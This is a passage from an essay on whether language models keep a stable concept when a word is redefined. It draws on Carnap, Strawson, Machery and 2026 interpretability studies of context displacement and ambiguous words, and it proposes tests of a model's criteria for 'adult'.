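Carnap required the new concept to be similar enough to replace the old one in most cases, but he didn't require a close match. It is hard to say how different the new concept can be before it changes the subject. When astronomers argued over whether Pluto was a planet, they proposed different criteria but thought they were disagreeing about the same thing. Strawson's objection is strongest when someone gives a word an unrelated meaning, such as using "planet" to mean river, and weaker when they slightly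 change what the word covers.

### How ordinary context changes a word's vector

Two studies from 2026 show why it is hard to count concepts by comparing vectors. Hu and colleagues describe context as a *displacement*, the difference between a word's vector in a given context and its vector in a neutral sentence. Any two vectors differ by some displacement, so this description alone doesn't show that a stable concept underlies them. Their evidence comes from patterns in the displacements. For instance, words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to have smaller displacements.

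The researchers also tested whether one model's displacements could predict another's. Suppose that in one model, a context's displacement of "cat" has a similarity of 0.6 to its displacement of "dog" and 0.2 to its displacement of "chair". The predicted displacement of "cat" in a second model is then 75% of the second model's displacement of "dog" plus 25% of its displacement of "chair". The actual test used about 80% of the vocabulary to predict the rest, and did clearly better than random predictions in all three models they tried it on.

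Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts have stable relations to one another but shift flexibly with context. These shifts are systematic enough to predict, which is some evidence for a component that contexts share. But the procedure predicts how a known context will affect a new word, and testing redefinition would require predicting the effect of a new context. Their contexts also didn't redefine any of the words.

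Ambiguous words offer a comparison, because their meaning does change with context. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B on pairs of sentences that used a word in different senses. In one pair, the first sentence was about a cat chasing a mouse and the second was about a wireless mouse that needed new batteries. The word's vectors in the two sentences were furthest apart in the middle layers and became more similar again in the late layers. The next-token predictions, read with the logit lens, differed most in the final layers.

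The two senses of "mouse" refer to different things, and most people would call them different concepts. If their vectors can become more similar while their effects on the output diverge, then similar vectors don't show that a model is using one concept. Part of the problem may be the use of cosine similarity as the measure, because a few large components that most vectors share can hide smaller differences that affect the output.

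Scott and colleagues also used activation patching and concluded that the late vectors still determine the output. Some of their sentences were poorly suited to patching. For example, in "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the clue comes after "bank", so the vectors at that word are identical and swapping them can't change anything. Sentences that give the clue first, such as those about a "dark cloud" and a "data cloud", avoid this problem.

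The same measurements would be useful for stipulated meanings. If a model handled "doctor" redefined to mean "forest" the way it handles an existing second sense, the vectors for the ordinary and stipulated meanings should also separate most in the middle layers. A different pattern would suggest that following a definition involves more than selecting a sense.

### What the accounts predict

The accounts describe people and languages, so the predictions for models below are extrapolations. A dash means that an account makes no clear prediction.

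| | Stable default | Constant rule | Occasion-sensitivity | Built for the moment | Inferential role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference from the ordinary meaning | yes | none, if the rule is the whole mechanism | – | yes, if the word itself is a cue | – |
| Synonyms of the redefined word | – | change with it | – | change if the context links them | – |
| Borderline cases | change more than clear cases | change as the rule requires | can change with the purpose of the question | clear cases can change too | – |
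| Inferences | some still follow the default | follow the new content | – | follow the strongest cues | follow the new meaning once the model has adopted it |
| Early and late layers | ordinary meaning first, then adapted | – | – | context matters throughout | – |
| After the stipulation ends | return to the default | return to the earlier content | – | return only as far as the cues do | – |

The findings so far cover these predictions unevenly.

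| | Most relevant finding |
|---|---|
| Interference from the ordinary meaning | average interference was positive in all 11 models in the Stroop-style experiment |
| Synonyms of the redefined word | no direct test |
| Borderline cases | GPT-5.6 Terra applied a narrower meaning of "Trademarks", but could do so by checking a list |
| Inferences | two of three models simplified a Boolean expression by the old meaning of its notation |
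| Early and late layers | with reordered weekdays, the old order remained at the word and the new one appeared at the end of the prompt |
| After the stipulation ends | a definition meant only for the next sentence apparently still had some effect after it |

The interference results fit a stable default best, but they are also compatible with concepts built anew in each context. Casasanto and Lupyan say that the details of a concept depend on how cues interact with the context. The word "doctor" is itself a cue for "hospital". A constant rule doesn't predict interference, but it doesn't exclude it, since people can know a rule perfectly and still be slow to apply it.

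The weekday result also seems to favour a default that the model later adapts. However, the design guarantees some context-free starting point, because a model starts with the same vector for a token in every prompt, before any layer adds information from the context. That vector need not contain any criteria for applying the word. The reversed truth probes suggest that there is no default to adapt, because their readings were already reversed at the depth where the probes first became reliable.

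A model will also always return to a word's ordinary meaning in a new conversation, so only a redefinition that ends partway through a conversation can distinguish the accounts. The only such result comes from a single model and is weak evidence.

### Whether the question has an answer

Some of the disagreement may be about the word "concept". In *The Conceptual Mind* (2015), Machery argues that people access concepts independently of context, while Casasanto and Lupyan argue that all concepts are ad hoc. Genone, reviewing the book, thinks the key question is whether the bodies of knowledge they all describe are what we should call concepts. Machery concludes that psychologists should probably abandon the notion of a concept, although he defends stable defaults.

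Mixed evidence from a model could make this view attractive. The model might apply any new age limit to "adult", which would suggest a constant rule. It might also leave "grown-up" unchanged, which would suggest that the prompt had created a new word, and its answers might still lean towards 18, which would suggest a default. Once we knew all this, there might be nothing left to discover about whether the model had one concept of an adult or two.

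Genone doubts that concepts could turn out to be a mistake, given how much theories of the mind depend on them. A more practical objection is that even if nothing settles how many concepts a model has, narrower questions, such as whether it still leans towards 18 after a stipulation ends, have definite answers. A clinic that uses a model to check consent forms needs to know how the model will classify a 17-year-old patient.

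### What an examiner would have to test

Before stating a model's criteria for "adult", an outside examiner should check whether the model has a stable default for the word when prompts don't define it. The examiner should ask about people of various ages in many ordinary prompts and for different purposes, such as buying a train ticket, drinking alcohol and consenting to surgery. If the model's answer about a 19-year-old depends on the purpose, the examiner can't state one age limit for the word.

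The examiner should then set unusual limits, such as 17 and 23, and ask about people just above and below them. The model could succeed just by comparing numbers, so success wouldn't show that it had adapted its ordinary concept of an adult. Giving the same definitions to an invented word, such as "norp", would show how much the ordinary concept helps or hinders the model.

The next questions should leave out the redefined word. The examiner could ask whether a 17-year-old is a grown-up, and whether she can sign a form that only adults may sign. The examiner should then say that the special definition no longer applies and repeat the original questions. A second conversation of similar length, on the same topic but without the definition, would show whether any remaining change in the answers came from the definition or from the longer prompt.

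The examiner would also need access to the model's activations to claim that it uses a shared component. Suppose researchers found where the model represents a person's age and changed that value from 16 to 19. If every context used this representation, the verdict should switch to "adult" when the minimum age for an adult is 18 but stay the same when it is 21. The intervention should also work in contexts the researchers didn't use to find the representation, and it should change other answers that depend on age, such as how many years until the person turns 30.

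A statement of a concept's criteria should specify the contexts in which they were tested. An examiner who has asked only about legal documents might be able to say that the model counts people as adults from 18 in those documents, unless a document gives another age. The examiner would have to test train tickets too before saying the same about them.
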